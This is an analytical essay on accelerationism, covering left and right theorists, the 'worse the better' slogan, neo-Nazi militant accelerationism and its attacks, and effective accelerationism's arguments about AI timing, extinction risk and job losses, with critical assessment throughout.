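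Xenogothic gives a gentler reading, in which praxis means action that some institution has approved and anti-praxis means acting without waiting for that approval. The post borrows Fisher's comparison, from his last lectures, of the economy to the weather. Experts can forecast it and profit from it, but "they can't change the weather". No banker could wish away the crash of 2008, although it consisted entirely of things people were doing and believing.

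The most detailed argument is in Edmund Berger's post *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (Synthetic Zero, 2017). Anyone who wants to steer an economy must know what is happening in it, and Berger argues that this gets harder as more people and firms affect one another. He draws on the British cybernetician Ross Ashby, who built homeostats, devices that changed their own settings until they reached a balance together. Four connected homeostats with 25 settings each have 390,625 possible combinations, and Ashby's found a balance in a couple of seconds. With a hundred homeostats, the number of combinations would have 140 digits, and the search would take far longer than the age of the universe.

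Berger concludes that a government could make society manageable only by simplifying it, which would mean restricting the movement of people, goods and money and holding back new tools. A left government that wanted to develop technology would therefore end up suppressing it. He expects control to pass to smaller firms and finally to individuals, and he recommends exit, which means people leaving the systems they dislike instead of trying to govern them.

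The arithmetic is right, but it applies to machines that search blindly and all have to settle at once. If each of the hundred can find its own setting and keep it, they need at most 2,500 trials between them. Ashby drew this conclusion himself, and much of society works this way. A town can repair its water pipes without consulting the steel industry. Berger is also wrong that control requires a planner to tabulate every variable. A thermostat keeps a room warm by measuring only the temperature, even when someone has left a window open.

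Governments have changed the course of technology by acting together. After scientists found that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to phase them out, and manufacturers switched to other chemicals. If Berger's argument were sound, this treaty would have been impossible. But one treaty about one family of gases does not prove that anyone can redirect capitalism in the way Srnicek and Williams hope.

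Williams had already accepted that nobody can predict a complex system. In *Escape Velocities* he proposes steering by *mêtis*, the Greek word for the cunning skill of working with difficult material and adjusting as it responds. Planners would model a policy's possible results, try it, and learn from what happened. This is sensible, and most good government probably works this way. But when a policy fails, the people it was tried on suffer the consequences, as dockers would if a government automated their port and then discovered that it was a mistake.

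In *A Marxist heresy*, Cunningham warns against confusing "speeding up" with "steering", and doubts that the manifesto's distinction between speed and acceleration keeps them apart. He adds that people living through rapid change have trouble telling whether it is taking them beyond capitalism or only spreading capitalism further. A left government trying to steer the change could therefore impose years of hardship and end up with a more efficient capitalism.

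### Berardi's objection

Franco Berardi, an Italian writer who was active in the radical Autonomia movement of the 1970s, rejects the hope that a faster capitalism will wreck itself and make steering unnecessary. In *Accelerationism Questioned from the Point of View of the Body* (2013), from the same issue of e-flux journal, he writes that "the power of capital is not based on stability". He argues that companies profit from catastrophes, and that automatic systems now make many of the decisions as fast as the catastrophes unfold.

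Berardi thinks faster capitalism would weaken its opponents before it weakened itself, because human attention and nerves can speed up only so far before people panic. Exhausted, frightened people also find it hard to trust one another, and they would need that trust to build anything better. He adds that a better society may never arrive, even if today's machines make it possible.

The years after 2008 support him. Governments rescued the banks and then cut public spending, and Fisher judged that the crisis had strengthened the power of capital. There is less evidence for Berardi's account of the nerves. Rosa recalls that early railway passengers often became ill from watching the landscape rush past, until they learned to look into the distance, and people now take the train to relax. Some of today's panic may pass too. Rosa and colleagues also expect endless growth to undermine itself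 eventually by damaging nature and people's minds, though they do not suggest that something better must follow.

The objection has little force against Srnicek and Williams, who never relied on collapse. Like Heinrich's criticism of Marx, it counts against anyone who tells the victims of a crisis that their suffering is bringing the end of capitalism closer.

Berardi is much less helpful about what to do. *Critique of Accelerationism* (2017) describes his alternative as a "post-politics" of ironic detachment, aesthetic cultivation and therapy. Some of this might comfort a dismissed typesetter, but it would not replace the lost wages.

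### If nobody steers, is nobody to blame?

People are not usually to blame for what they could not have prevented. If nobody can steer the economy, it seems to follow that nobody has to answer for the harm it does. Garton does not draw this conclusion, but he makes it easy to draw by laughing at people who try to save humanity.

This reasoning confuses the process with the harm it causes. Even if nobody could have stopped the power loom, Parliament could have helped feed the weavers. When John Bowring told the House of Commons in 1835 that their suffering was temporary, members were debating a proposal to support the weavers' wages, which they rejected. They were answerable for that decision, whatever they thought about the future of weaving.

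Xenogothic's reading guide compares asking for a praxis of accelerationism to asking for a praxis of gravity. Nobody can repeal gravity, but people put handrails on stairs because of it, and a landlord who leaves them off can't blame gravity when a tenant falls. Similarly, even if nobody can stop acceleration, people can still be responsible for protecting those it harms.

The same applies to Fisher's weather metaphor. Nobody could wish away the crash, but ministers decided whom to rescue from it. Xenogothic writes that those in power would have bailed out the bankers whichever party they belonged to. If so, the parties differed little, but the rescue was still a decision rather than a natural event like rain.

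Relief also requires far less knowledge than steering. An official planning the clothing industry would have to predict fashions, wages abroad and advances in sewing machines, but to help a seamstress, the official needs to know only that she has lost her job. Even if Berger's argument about complexity were sound, it would not be a reason to oppose unemployment pay.

An unconditional accelerationist could answer that competition rules out relief too. Suppose a firm automates because its rivals have, saves £4 million a year and could give the people it dismisses £2 million between them. That would take only half a year's savings, but a rival that paid nothing would be £2 million ahead. A law requiring every firm in the country to pay removes this advantage. Firms may then move abroad, which limits how generous one country can be but is rarely a reason to offer nothing. Some countries with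 generous unemployment pay, including Denmark, have stayed rich and adopted new technology quickly.

Rosa goes further and argues that such protections helped modern societies speed up. The rule of law and the welfare state made people's lives predictable, and people who know what will happen to them if they fail can plan and invest. He worries that these institutions are now too slow. If he is right, relief should not wait for a debate. Existing unemployment insurance can pay dismissed workers this month, even if the change was sudden.

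The belief that nobody steers can also do harm. A reader who commented on Berger's post warned that if people leave the process to itself, they should expect "someone or something or some group" to try to steer it without their knowledge. Companies choose which jobs to automate, and governments choose whom to tax. It would suit both if the people they dismissed and taxed thought nobody controlled these decisions.

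## Who wants to make things worse on purpose?

Many newspaper readers now take accelerationism to mean that things should get worse so that the system collapses sooner and something better replaces it. The neo-Nazis who use the word do believe this. It is hard to find a theorist who does, although some have written sentences that are easy to read that way. People who never called themselves accelerationists have also hoped for much the same thing.

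### The quarrel over "the worse the better"

Xenogothic dates the change in accelerationism's popular meaning to the late 2010s, when it became better known as a "half-baked terroristic strategy". The suspicion that accelerationists want to make things worse is older, because Noys made it part of his definition. *The Persistence of the Negative* (Noys, 2010) kept the slogan "the worse the better" from his blog post and tied it to Marx's remark that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself, a barrier the French writers of the 1970s wanted to crash through.

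In Noys's own account, these writers wanted more of capitalism's power to dissolve and fragment. That power can loosen a village's hold over its young people, who may be delighted, or leave the village without a harvest, which pleases nobody. The slogan covers both cases, but most people would use the word "worse" only for the lost harvest.

Defenders of the theorists say Noys got them wrong. In *The Accelerationist Vertigo (II)*, a discussion with Jiménez de Cisneros, Maya Kronic, who co-edited the 2014 accelerationist reader under the name Robin Mackay, called it an "erroneous view" that accelerationists want to speed up capitalism's contradictions, meaning the conflicts built into it, such as employers' wish to pay workers little and sell them a lot. According to Kronic, none of the theorists recommends this, and Deleuze and Guattari had written that nothing ever died of contradictions.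 James Trafford and Peter Wolfendale, who edited a 2019 issue of the philosophy journal Angelaki, blame the misconception on Noys's slogan. Fisher also thought it a misunderstanding, at least of the left strand. His essay *Accelerate Management* (2017) fits that view, since he complains there that office work has become "a simulation of productivity", full of surveys and logbooks that exist so that people can be seen working.

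The texts support most of this defence. Srnicek and Williams asked for a basic income and a shorter working week, which would make capitalism easier to live under. Land does not want a revolt, so he has no reason to want misery that might cause one.

But Kronic's denial is too sweeping. Just before it, Kronic describes one kind of accelerationist who expects capitalism to break up social, political and even biological norms so thoroughly that capitalism will not survive. That is very close to what Noys was describing. Mackay and Avanessian's *Introduction* to the reader rejects waiting for capitalism to collapse from its contradictions, but proposes accelerating its "uprooting, alienating" tendencies. A tenant farmer facing eviction would probably see that as a plan to make things worse.

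Armen Avanessian, the reader's other editor, came closest to the disputed idea. Fallmeier and Krämer's *Geschwindigkeit und Macht* reprints a German sentence from 2013 in which he says that all accelerationist thinking rests on the judgement that one should answer capitalism's contradictions with *Zuspitzung*, which means sharpening something or bringing it to a head. He then warns against a cynical trust in *politique du pire* and against the hope that deeper crises will make capitalism implode. So he wants to sharpen the contradictions but doesn't expect misery or collapse to do any good, and he doesn't explain what the sharpening would achieve.

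Sympathetic writers have repeated Noys's reading too. In e-flux, Williams quoted Noys's definition without objecting and wrote that Land had taken "the worse the better" to "new heights of sick perversity". That is unfair to Land, who is indifferent to misery but has no plan that depends on it. In *No Speed Limit*, Shaviro describes a hope that "exacerbating our current conditions" will make them explode. But in Vice's *Is Consuming Like Crazy the Best Way to End Capitalism*, he calls the idea that worse is better "obviously foolish" and doubts that many accelerationists hold it.

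Noys's best example of someone who did hold something like this view was Franco Berardi. In his essay for Eurozine, Noys objects to the belief that history advances by its "bad side", and he cites Berardi's claim that the crisis of 2008 was already the demise of capitalism. By 2013, however, Berardi was arguing that capitalism thrives on catastrophe. Noys had identified a real temptation, but it is a poor definition of accelerationism because it leaves out most of the people who later took the name.

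### An old slogan

The idea that worse is better is much older than accelerationism. John Adams used the phrase in an 1814 letter about the years before the American Revolution, though writers often credit it to Nikolai Chernyshevsky, the Russian radical whose novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863) inspired a generation of revolutionaries.

English speakers often attribute the slogan "the worse, the better" to Lenin, on thin evidence. The most damaging story about him concerns the famine of 1891–92, which killed roughly 400,000 Russians, many of them through cholera and typhus. Vasily Vodovozov, who knew Lenin's family in Samara, recalled that the young Lenin refused to help with relief because he thought the famine would break up the peasant economy and bring industry, and eventually socialism, sooner. Vodovozov published this some thirty years later, as a political opponent, so he may have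 exaggerated.

Lenin's published theory is more careful and treats suffering as only one of the conditions for revolution. In 1915 he described a revolutionary situation as one in which the rulers can no longer rule in the old way, the poor suffer more than usual, and ordinary people become much more active. Even then, he wrote, no revolution follows unless the revolutionary class is able to act. A starving village may meet none of these conditions except suffering.

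Marx had given the thesis its best-known form in *Capital* (1867). He argued that as ownership passes into fewer hands, the workers' misery grows, and so does the revolt of a class that factory work has trained and organized. People who quote this tend to leave out the training and organization. Leon Trotsky, who helped lead the Russian revolution of 1917 and later wrote its history, observed that if privation were enough to cause an uprising, the masses would always be in revolt.

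Alexis de Tocqueville thought nearly the opposite of the misery thesis. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he found that France had been growing richer before 1789, and that the revolution was strongest in regions where people's lives had improved most. He reasoned that people put up with a hardship that seems inevitable but lose patience once they see that somebody could remove it. In 1962, the American sociologist James Davies combined the two ideas, arguing that revolutions come when a long improvement ends in a sharp reversal and people suddenly get much less than they had learned to expect. Davies worked from a few famous revolutions and paid less attention to reversals that did not lead to revolution.

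Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, to find out whether long unemployment made people rebel. The villagers instead dropped out of clubs and political life, and borrowed about half as many library books as before, though they had all day to read. Marienthal was a single village, but it had lost almost all its work at once, so if misery alone caused revolt, it should have happened there.

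### Hoping for a bad ruler

The German Communists made a disastrous bet of this kind. In the early 1930s they treated the Social Democrats as their main enemy, and in August 1931 they supported a Nazi-backed referendum to bring down the Social Democratic government of Prussia. That October one of their leaders, Hermann Remmele, told parliament that a Nazi government would ruin itself faster than any other, and that the workers would then unite. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and within weeks the police were arresting thousands of Communists.

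Žižek made a much milder bet in November 2016, when he told Britain's Channel 4 News that he would vote for Donald Trump if he were American. He said Trump horrified him, but he thought that Hillary Clinton stood for a stagnant status quo, that American institutions would prevent fascism, and that a Trump victory might force both parties to rethink themselves. Several commentators called this accelerationism, although Žižek has since criticized accelerationists as too optimistic.

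Some of the awakening that the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek hoped for did come. The Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing group, grew from about 6,000 members before the 2016 election to more than 90,000 five years later. But the Democrats nominated Joe Biden in 2020, and Trump won again in 2024. Officials in the first Trump administration also separated more than 5,000 children from their parents at the Mexican border. Any assessment of Žižek's remark has to include those children, and he did not face that risk himself.

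Some Chinese dissidents use a similar idea as a bitter joke. They call Xi Jinping "Accelerator-in-Chief", a play on "chief architect" of reform, the state media's title for Deng Xiaoping. The theory is that Xi's repression and mistakes are hastening the end of the Communist Party, and some conclude that people should let him continue.

In November 2022 part of this seemed to come true. After years of strict pandemic lockdowns, a fire in an Ürümqi apartment block killed ten people, and many Chinese believed the restrictions had hindered their escape. Protests spread to several cities, and within weeks the government abandoned its lockdown policy. Worsening conditions had brought a concession without weakening Xi's hold on office, and he remains in power. For people who cannot vote, the joke may be a way to live with conditions they can't change rather than a choice to make them worse.

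### Militant accelerationism

Militant accelerationists, the neo-Nazis and other white supremacists who want society to collapse, do seek harm as a means. Older fascists expected to seize the state and use it. According to the Swedish scholar Mattias Gardell, writing in 2022, militant accelerationists think the state and most of the public are beyond saving, and they accept that the collapse they want would kill most ordinary white people, the people they say they are fighting for.

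The strategy took shape among American neo-Nazis in the 1970s and 1980s. Joseph Tommasi, who founded the National Socialist Liberation Front in 1974, gave up on winning the public over and called for terror. After a rival neo-Nazi shot him dead in 1975, James Mason developed the idea in a newsletter, *Siege*, which later became a book. Hardly anyone read it until the 2010s, when members of the internet forum Iron March revived it. The Atomwaffen Division, which grew out of the forum, treated Mason as its teacher, and its members and associates were linked to five killings in the United States in 2017 and 2018.

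The Christchurch killer murdered 51 people, the youngest of them three years old. A New Zealand royal commission reported in 2020 that he had acted alone and had formed his views largely online. Attackers who cited or imitated him killed 23 people in El Paso and 2 in the German city of Halle later in 2019, and 10 in Buffalo and 2 in Bratislava in 2022. Together, the five attacks killed 88 people in under four years. Not all the killers called themselves accelerationists, and researchers disagree about how many of them to count as such.

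Governments have since moved against the groups that spread the idea. Britain banned the Terrorgram Collective, a neo-Nazi network on the messaging service Telegram, in April 2024. The United States listed it as a terrorist organization in January 2025, citing the Bratislava murders among other attacks, and Australia did the same that June. American prosecutors charged two of its alleged leaders, Dallas Humber and Matthew Allison, with soliciting hate crimes and the murder of federal officials, and Humber pleaded guilty in 2025. Brandon Russell, who founded the Atomwaffen Division, received a 20-year sentence in August 2025 for plotting to attack Baltimore's electricity supply.

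Far-right attacks are a modest share of terrorism in Europe. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 58 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in 2024 and classed one as right-wing. Member states classify their own cases by differing rules, so the true share is probably higher. In October 2024 Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that the extreme right took up about a quarter of MI5's counter-terrorism work, that 13% of the people MI5 was investigating for terrorism were under 18, and that the extreme right drew especially on young people.

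### What links the killers to Land?

Xenogothic's *Anomalous Worlds* (2019), written days after the Christchurch murders, argues that the attacker's accelerationism should be "completely unrecognisable" to anyone who knows the theory. This is right on the substance. Land wants capitalism to run without restraint until machines outgrow us, and he does not want a race war that would destroy the factories. Tommasi and Mason had also worked out their strategy before Land published his first book in 1992. Nobody has shown that the Christchurch killer read Land.

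However, the neo-Nazis probably did pick up the word from Land's readers. Zack Beauchamp, a journalist who traced the connection for Vox in 2019, thought it most likely spread through neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement in which Land was a leading writer, because its followers shared websites with the racist alt-right. In 2018 the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors American hate groups, found users of a neo-Nazi blog who said neoreaction had been a step on their way there. Land himself recommended writings by the Order of Nine Angles, a Satanist group that has influenced violent neo-Nazis. This ugly connection is evidence of shared reading, but it falls well short of showing a shared plan.

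Noys thinks the theorists cannot disown the killers so easily, since misunderstandings of accelerationism grew out of "the ambiguities and tensions" in accelerationism itself. He adds that for these attackers an ideology works more like a label or a meme. If so, the philosophy explains little about their crimes. Land's writing gave them no reason to kill, but it also offered no objection to killing, because his theory gives no weight to ruined lives.

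Noys compares the attacks to the strategy of tension in Italy, where far-right bombers hoped to frighten the public into accepting authoritarian rule. Bombs killed 17 people at a Milan bank in 1969 and 85 at Bologna railway station in 1980, but Italy remained a democracy. Both groups used terror to try to change what the public would accept, though the Italian bombers wanted a stronger state and militant accelerationists want to destroy the present one entirely.

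### Whom do voters turn to after a crash?

In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch compared voting before and after systemic banking crises, using the results of more than 800 national elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. After a crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, equivalent to a rise from 10% to 13%. Far-left parties made no comparable gain. Government majorities shrank, parliaments became more divided, and street protests became more common.

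Neither ordinary recessions nor severe slumps that began outside the banks had the same effect. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters see a banking crisis as the fault of elites and resent paying for the rescue. Most of the political effects faded within about ten years.

These results count against the hope of some on the left that a crash would help their cause. They offer militant accelerationists only limited encouragement, because voting for a far-right party is a long way from bringing down society. The averages come from rich countries with elections, so they are a poor guide to a place like Russia in 1917. There are also exceptions. In Sweden the Social Democrats won the 1932 election, during the Depression, with a plan for public works, and governed almost without a break until 1976. They had a large party, strong unions and a programme ready before the crisis came.

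Germany's experience in the same years only partly supports the misery thesis. Gary King and colleagues found in a 2008 study that unemployed Germans tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis gained more among people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who still had work but feared poverty. So hardship pushed some people left, but it pushed more people toward the Nazis. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues found in 2021 that the Nazi vote rose more in districts where the government's spending cuts and tax rises had hit harder, so relief might have reduced Hitler's support.

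An economic crash can do further damage if the people it has made poorer respond by electing a populist. In 2023 Funke, Schularick and Trebesch published a study of 51 populist presidents and prime ministers, of left and right, who held office between 1900 and 2020. Fifteen years after such a leader took power, income per head was on average about 10% lower than in comparable countries.

### Do violent campaigns succeed?

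Militant accelerationists might answer that they never counted on elections. The best-known evidence on uprisings is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns achieved their aims, against 26% of the mainly violent ones. Five years after a successful campaign, the chance that the country was a democracy was 57% if the campaign had been nonviolent and below 6% if it had been violent.

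Violent campaigns may fail more often because they face worse governments, since people take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless. Chenoweth and Stephan still found a gap after adjusting for the regime's type and strength, though no statistical adjustment can remove the doubt entirely. Critics also point out that many campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that stone-throwing and arson by unarmed crowds often accompanied moves towards democracy, so dividing movements into peaceful and violent is too simple. Their finding concerns riots, which are very different from murdering worshippers.

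Chenoweth later extended the data to 627 campaigns, up to 2019, and found that both nonviolent and violent campaigns had become less likely to succeed. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded. Governments have learned to handle protest, and movements that form quickly online often lack the organization to keep going.

Terrorism has achieved its goals less often than armed revolt in general. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups on the American government's terrorist list and found that they achieved only 3 of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of theirs, partly because the public concluded that such people could not be bargained with. The Christchurch attack also turned the public against the attacker. Thousands of New Zealanders gathered to mourn with their Muslim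 neighbours, and within a month parliament had voted 119 to 1 to ban most semi-automatic weapons.

Chenoweth and Stephan explain the advantage of nonviolent campaigns mainly by their size. The average one drew about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent campaign, because people who would never use violence will march, boycott a shop or stay away from work. But protesting in these ways takes money and time, and people in misery have less of both. A miner with savings or a union strike fund can stay out for months, while one whose children are hungry may return to work within days.

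## What does effective accelerationism say about the costs of AI?

Unlike militant accelerationists, supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, want less suffering, and they think the quickest way to reduce it is to build artificial intelligence as fast as possible. In their view, people are already dying for lack of AI, so waiting causes harm. They offer much less to people who lose their jobs to it.

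### The "will of the universe"

The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them fear that AI could kill everyone and want to slow its development. In 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter users set out to oppose them. The best known called himself Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a company that designs AI chips.

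Jezos and Bayeslord, another member of the group, explained the philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from the American physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb the energy and give it off as heat. They conclude that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more and more energy. Living things do this by multiplying, and intelligent ones do it better because they can find new supplies. Markets do it too, by moving resources to whoever can use them, so Jezos and Bayeslord call capitalism "a form of intelligence", an idea they credit to Land. They want people to help this process, which they describe as following the "will of the universe".

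Physics does not support that last step. England's idea builds on a theorem that compares the chance of a process with the chance of its reverse. The more heat a process gives off, the less likely it is to reverse, which is why ash does not turn back into a log. The theorem does not imply that we should burn the log, or how fast. The sun also turns far more energy into heat than all life on earth does, without any intelligence. One reader of the *Notes* asked what we would think of a doctor who declined to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wanted the nutrients in her body back.

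Jezos and Bayeslord have a better argument against regulation. They cite the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who proved that the more the members of a population differ in fitness, the faster its average fitness rises. Suppose half of a population has 1.1 offspring each and the other half 0.9. The average is 1, and in the next generation it is 1.01. If the halves have 1.5 and 0.5 offspring instead, the average rises from 1 to 1.25. Jezos and Bayeslord infer that governments should let firms try many different things rather than force them all to do the same.

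The average jumps because the less successful half shrinks to a quarter of the population in one generation. In a market, the equivalent is weak firms closing and strong ones taking their customers. Customers gain, but the people who worked for the weak firms have to find other work. The *Notes* discuss "meta-organisms", meaning states and companies, at length but don't mention these workers.

### A machine that "serves us"

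Most people who know e/acc know it through Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of one of Silicon Valley's largest venture capital firms. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reports that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) leaves out the thermodynamics and argues for growth. Andreessen says that markets and technology reinforce each other in what he calls, after Land, the "techno-capital machine". In his account, prices fall, people spend the money they save on new things, and companies hire workers to make them.

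Land expects the same loop to leave people behind, but Andreessen writes that the machine "serves us", and he looks forward to the population reaching 50 billion and then spreading to other planets. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technology, whereas Land thinks the process propels itself.

Andreessen shares the left accelerationists' enthusiasm for machines but rejects nearly all their plans for them. Like Hayek, he thinks planners can never know enough to run an economy, because the knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers. He opposes a basic income, which he thinks would turn recipients into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". But he accepts a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, and argues that profits pay for it.

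Jezos and Bayeslord are closer to Land than Andreessen is. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it does not matter to them whether minds run on brains or on chips. They expect people to come to see attachment to the human form as we now see the belief that the sun goes round the earth. They add that we would not exist if every species in our ancestry had feared its successors. That is true, but it is an argument from the successors' point of view, and the Neanderthals gained nothing from our success.

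Verdon's defenders say this does not make him relaxed about extinction. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one of them says that Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness in it would be worth less. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is about whether markets keep AI in line with what people want. Andreessen argues that markets do this by forcing sellers who displease buyers to learn or go out of business. This works well for restaurants, but it could not correct an AI that killed its customers, because no customers would be left to switch to another seller.

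### Is delay a kind of murder?

Andreessen's central claim about suffering is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Marx had also described deaths that technology could have prevented, in India, where people starved in Poona because there was no railway.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The assumption most favorable to Andreessen is that a sufficiently advanced AI would prevent all these deaths from the day of its release. If so, each year of delay would result in 62 million deaths that the AI could have prevented.

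If there is also some chance that the AI kills everyone, each percentage point of that risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths in a world of about 8.3 billion people. A year of delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if safety researchers can use it to cut the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

| Risk if released now | Risk after a year's delay | Expected deaths the delay prevents | Deaths during the delay |
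|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 8 million | 62 million |
| 10% | 10% | none | 62 million |
| 10% | 9% | 83 million | 62 million |
| 50% | 45% | 415 million | 62 million |

If the risk starts at 10% and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is three years. After that, another year of work prevents slightly fewer deaths than the delay causes. The assumption that AI would stop all deaths at once is also far too optimistic, since doctors must test new treatments and get them to patients. If AI prevented only a third of deaths, a year's delay would cause about 21 million deaths, and the best wait would be fourteen years.

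Delay is clearly the greater harm if the danger from AI is tiny or if waiting does nothing to reduce it, and many supporters of e/acc believe one or both of these things. But Andreessen does not estimate the danger, although his accusation that slowing AI is a form of murder depends on how large it is. He lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names of a campaign to demoralise society.

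If someone who slows AI down is guilty of "murder" for every death that AI might have prevented, then someone who rushes it is also guilty for every death that more care would have prevented. Drug regulators have dealt with both kinds of error. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug agency, kept asking for more evidence about the sedative thalidomide. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children around the world, very few of them American. In the 1980s, AIDS activists accused the same agency of letting patients die while it tested drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures. Neither case shows that delay is always right or always wrong.

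### Bostrom's risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is not part of e/acc, makes the most careful version of the argument from delay. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of uncontrollable AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building such a machine to a dangerous heart operation. The patient may die during surgery, but the disease will be fatal without it.

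He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligent AI could cure ageing. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live for some 1,400 years on average. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than 40. So if the only choice is to launch the AI now or never, launching it gives people a longer expected life as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives instead of curing ageing, the limit would fall to 33%.

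In Bostrom's model, it is usually better to delay the launch. If the danger starts at 50% and researchers reduce it by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and at 5% it is best to launch immediately.

These waits are probably too short, because Bostrom's model overestimates deaths. He gives everyone the same one-in-forty chance of dying each year, which yields the right average lifespan but implies about 207 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The real number is lower because most people are young enough to have little chance of dying soon. With the real death rate, his formula gives a best wait of ten or eleven years in the 20% case, instead of eight months.

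Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or very poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds, so a policy that favours the worst off should move faster. This is a better argument than anything in the e/acc texts, because it starts from particular people who are suffering now. But it assumes that the cures would reach them, and the poor have often waited years for medicines that the rich already had.

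He advises developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or perhaps a few years to test it before full release, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest during the pause, because researchers will have the real system to study. He also warns that a badly run pause could push development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

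The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's argument as accelerationism, which he calls "abhorrent". He has a point, since Bostrom's models often favour reaching advanced AI sooner. But Bostrom treats extinction as a real possibility that should govern the timing, and he would let safety tests delay a launch, whereas e/acc has no equivalent delay.

Other critics object that Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter argued that by this reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality. Another, Jan Kulveit, complained that the calculation ignores people's wish for their children to live and for the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered and wanted to find out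 what one part of a fuller view implies, whereas Andreessen offers no such reservation.

### Who pays when the jobs go?

Andreessen thinks fears about work are mistaken. He argues that machines make workers more productive and that employers pay workers according to what they produce, so technology raises wages. He also argues that people will always want more things, so there will always be more jobs. Finally, he relies on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because every hour she spends typing costs her an hour of legal fees.

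The example works because a lawyer has only so many hours, but a company can run more copies of an AI. If it costs 50 cents to have an AI do what a typist does in an hour, nobody will pay a typist much more than that. Comparative advantage may still guarantee the typist a job, but at a wage too low to live on. Andreessen could answer that computing power will stay scarce, which would keep the price of AI work high, or that customers will pay extra for a human being. Either might be true, but Ricardo's principle doesn't guarantee it.

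Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create. The rest goes mostly to customers through lower prices, and Andreessen calls this philanthropy "by a 50:1 ratio". Suppose a translation program earns its maker £2 million and saves its users £98 million. If £60 million of that saving is money they used to pay translators, the ratio is still 49 to 1 even though the translators are £60 million poorer. The translators can use the program cheaply too, but that makes up for little of their loss.

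In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for job losses from AI in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Interest rates rose and technology firms cut back over the same period, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firms and excluded technology firms.

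Freelancers had felt the effects earlier. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that on the freelancing website Upwork, writers and others whose work was exposed to ChatGPT won about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less after its release. Highly rated freelancers did no better. These losses are fairly small, and the Danish study of chatbots found no average effect on pay or hours. But both American studies cover systems much weaker than today's, which often complete a day's programming by themselves.

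Existing protections also miss the people in these two studies. In most American states, unemployment insurance requires recent wages from an employer, so graduates who were never hired and most freelancers do not qualify. Because nobody dismissed them, they get no severance pay and do not appear in layoff counts. Andreessen's welfare system for the vulnerable would first need a way to identify them.

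### Choosing what to speed up

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that delaying technology is very harmful but, like Srnicek and Williams, thought its direction matters as well as its speed. He proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defensive, though he also lets it mean decentralised and democratic. This means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines, filters that remove viruses from indoor air, and software whose security can be proved mathematically.

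Developing some technologies faster can also make people safer. Better air filters would save people from ordinary infections now and reduce the chance that someone using AI could start a deadly pandemic. Buterin thinks AI is fundamentally different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most capable species. In January 2025 he suggested that governments should have the means to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

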